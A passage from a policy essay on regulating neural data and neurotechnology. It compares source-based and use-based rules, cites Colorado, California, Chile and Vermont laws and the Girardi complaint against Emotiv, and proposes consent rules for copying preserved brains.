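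British law already addresses a similar problem in genetics. It is a crime to hold someone's bodily material intending to analyse its DNA without consent, apart from listed exceptions such as medical treatment and criminal investigations, because Parliament recognised that a scrap of tissue contains information about a person. A law could likewise require specific consent before anyone maps the connections in a large part of an identifiable person's brain. Applying it to every cubic millimetre of cortex would burden ordinary research for little benefit, so it would need a threshold. A sensible one would be whether the map could reveal anything particular to the person, and for now only neuroscientists could judge when a map meets it.

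### Governing use, source or rights

Muñoz argues in *The Transmitter* that governments should regulate how people use brain data instead of where the data came from. World Economic Forum (2025) makes a similar case for technology-neutral rules focused on harms and rights. The main argument is that the source often has little to do with the harm. If an employer learns that a worker is depressed, it hardly matters to the worker whether a headband or a typing monitor revealed it. One sentence of California's workplace law contains both kinds of rule. It bans recognising emotions from any kind of data, which regulates use, and collecting neural data, which regulates source. The emotion recognition ban will probably protect far more workers, because very few employers own EEG equipment.

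Rules about where data comes from also burden researchers. Muñoz is concerned that definitions differ from state to state, making it harder for laboratories to collect and share data. A university that pools recordings from several states may have to work out whether each state's definition and research exemption apply, even though the experiment is the same everywhere.

A rule about use could also cover emulation. The law could forbid making a working copy of an identifiable person without that person's explicit permission, and let the permission or refusal last after death. The rule would apply whether a laboratory obtained its data from a living cortex or a frozen one, and whether it measured activity or structure. It would close several of the gaps in the table, including the one around connectomes. No legislature appears to have proposed such a rule, presumably because nobody can make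 such a copy yet.

The strongest argument for rules based on the source of data is that lawmakers can't regulate uses they haven't thought of. Cathy Kipp, the Colorado legislator who sponsored the state's 2024 act, asked in *The Colorado Sun* about recordings collected today, "what can you read from it five years from now". By the time a harmful use became obvious, the recordings would already have spread widely. Rules that apply at collection are also easier to enforce, because a regulator can find the company selling the headset, whereas training a model leaves no outward sign.

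Girardi's case supports both sides. Muñoz can point out that Emotiv was at fault for keeping and sharing recordings for purposes Girardi had not approved, which is a matter of use. But Girardi did not have to show that anyone had used his recordings harmfully. A law that punished only harmful uses would have let Emotiv keep them in its cloud indefinitely, so a rule about use has to count retention as a use or it will not cover the most common complaint.

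Supporters of neurorights, meaning rights that specifically protect the mind and brain, want the law to protect the person rather than regulate particular devices or uses. A constitutional right does not have to list what it covers, and Chile's judges could apply theirs to a product no statute had anticipated. But a right can achieve little if the law doesn't define or enforce it. Vermont's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, but it defines none of its terms and has no penalties. Cooley reports that legislators had removed the enforceable provisions from the bill. The act asks an advisory council to recommend definitions and protections by 15 January 2027.

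Critics also doubt that new rights are necessary, since human rights treaties already protect privacy and freedom of thought. Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata* treats this as an open question and notes that most countries already have data protection laws that would apply to consumer neurotechnology. The objection is persuasive for headsets, because enforcing existing law would solve most of the problem. It is weaker for someone who has died or for an emulation, because existing privacy rights mostly belong to living people, and calling them neurorights would not change that.

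For recordings of living people, a short rule requiring consent at collection and limiting retention would work well alongside bans on specific uses, such as monitoring employees' emotions or interrogating suspects. For preserved brains and connectomes, a rule about copying would achieve more than a wider definition of neural data, because the main danger to the donor is that someone might run a copy of the brain, rather than the scan data itself. Someone would also have to be able to enforce the copying rule in a hundred years. Legislators could give that job to a public body, much as courts and attorneys general supervise charitable trusts long after their founders have died.
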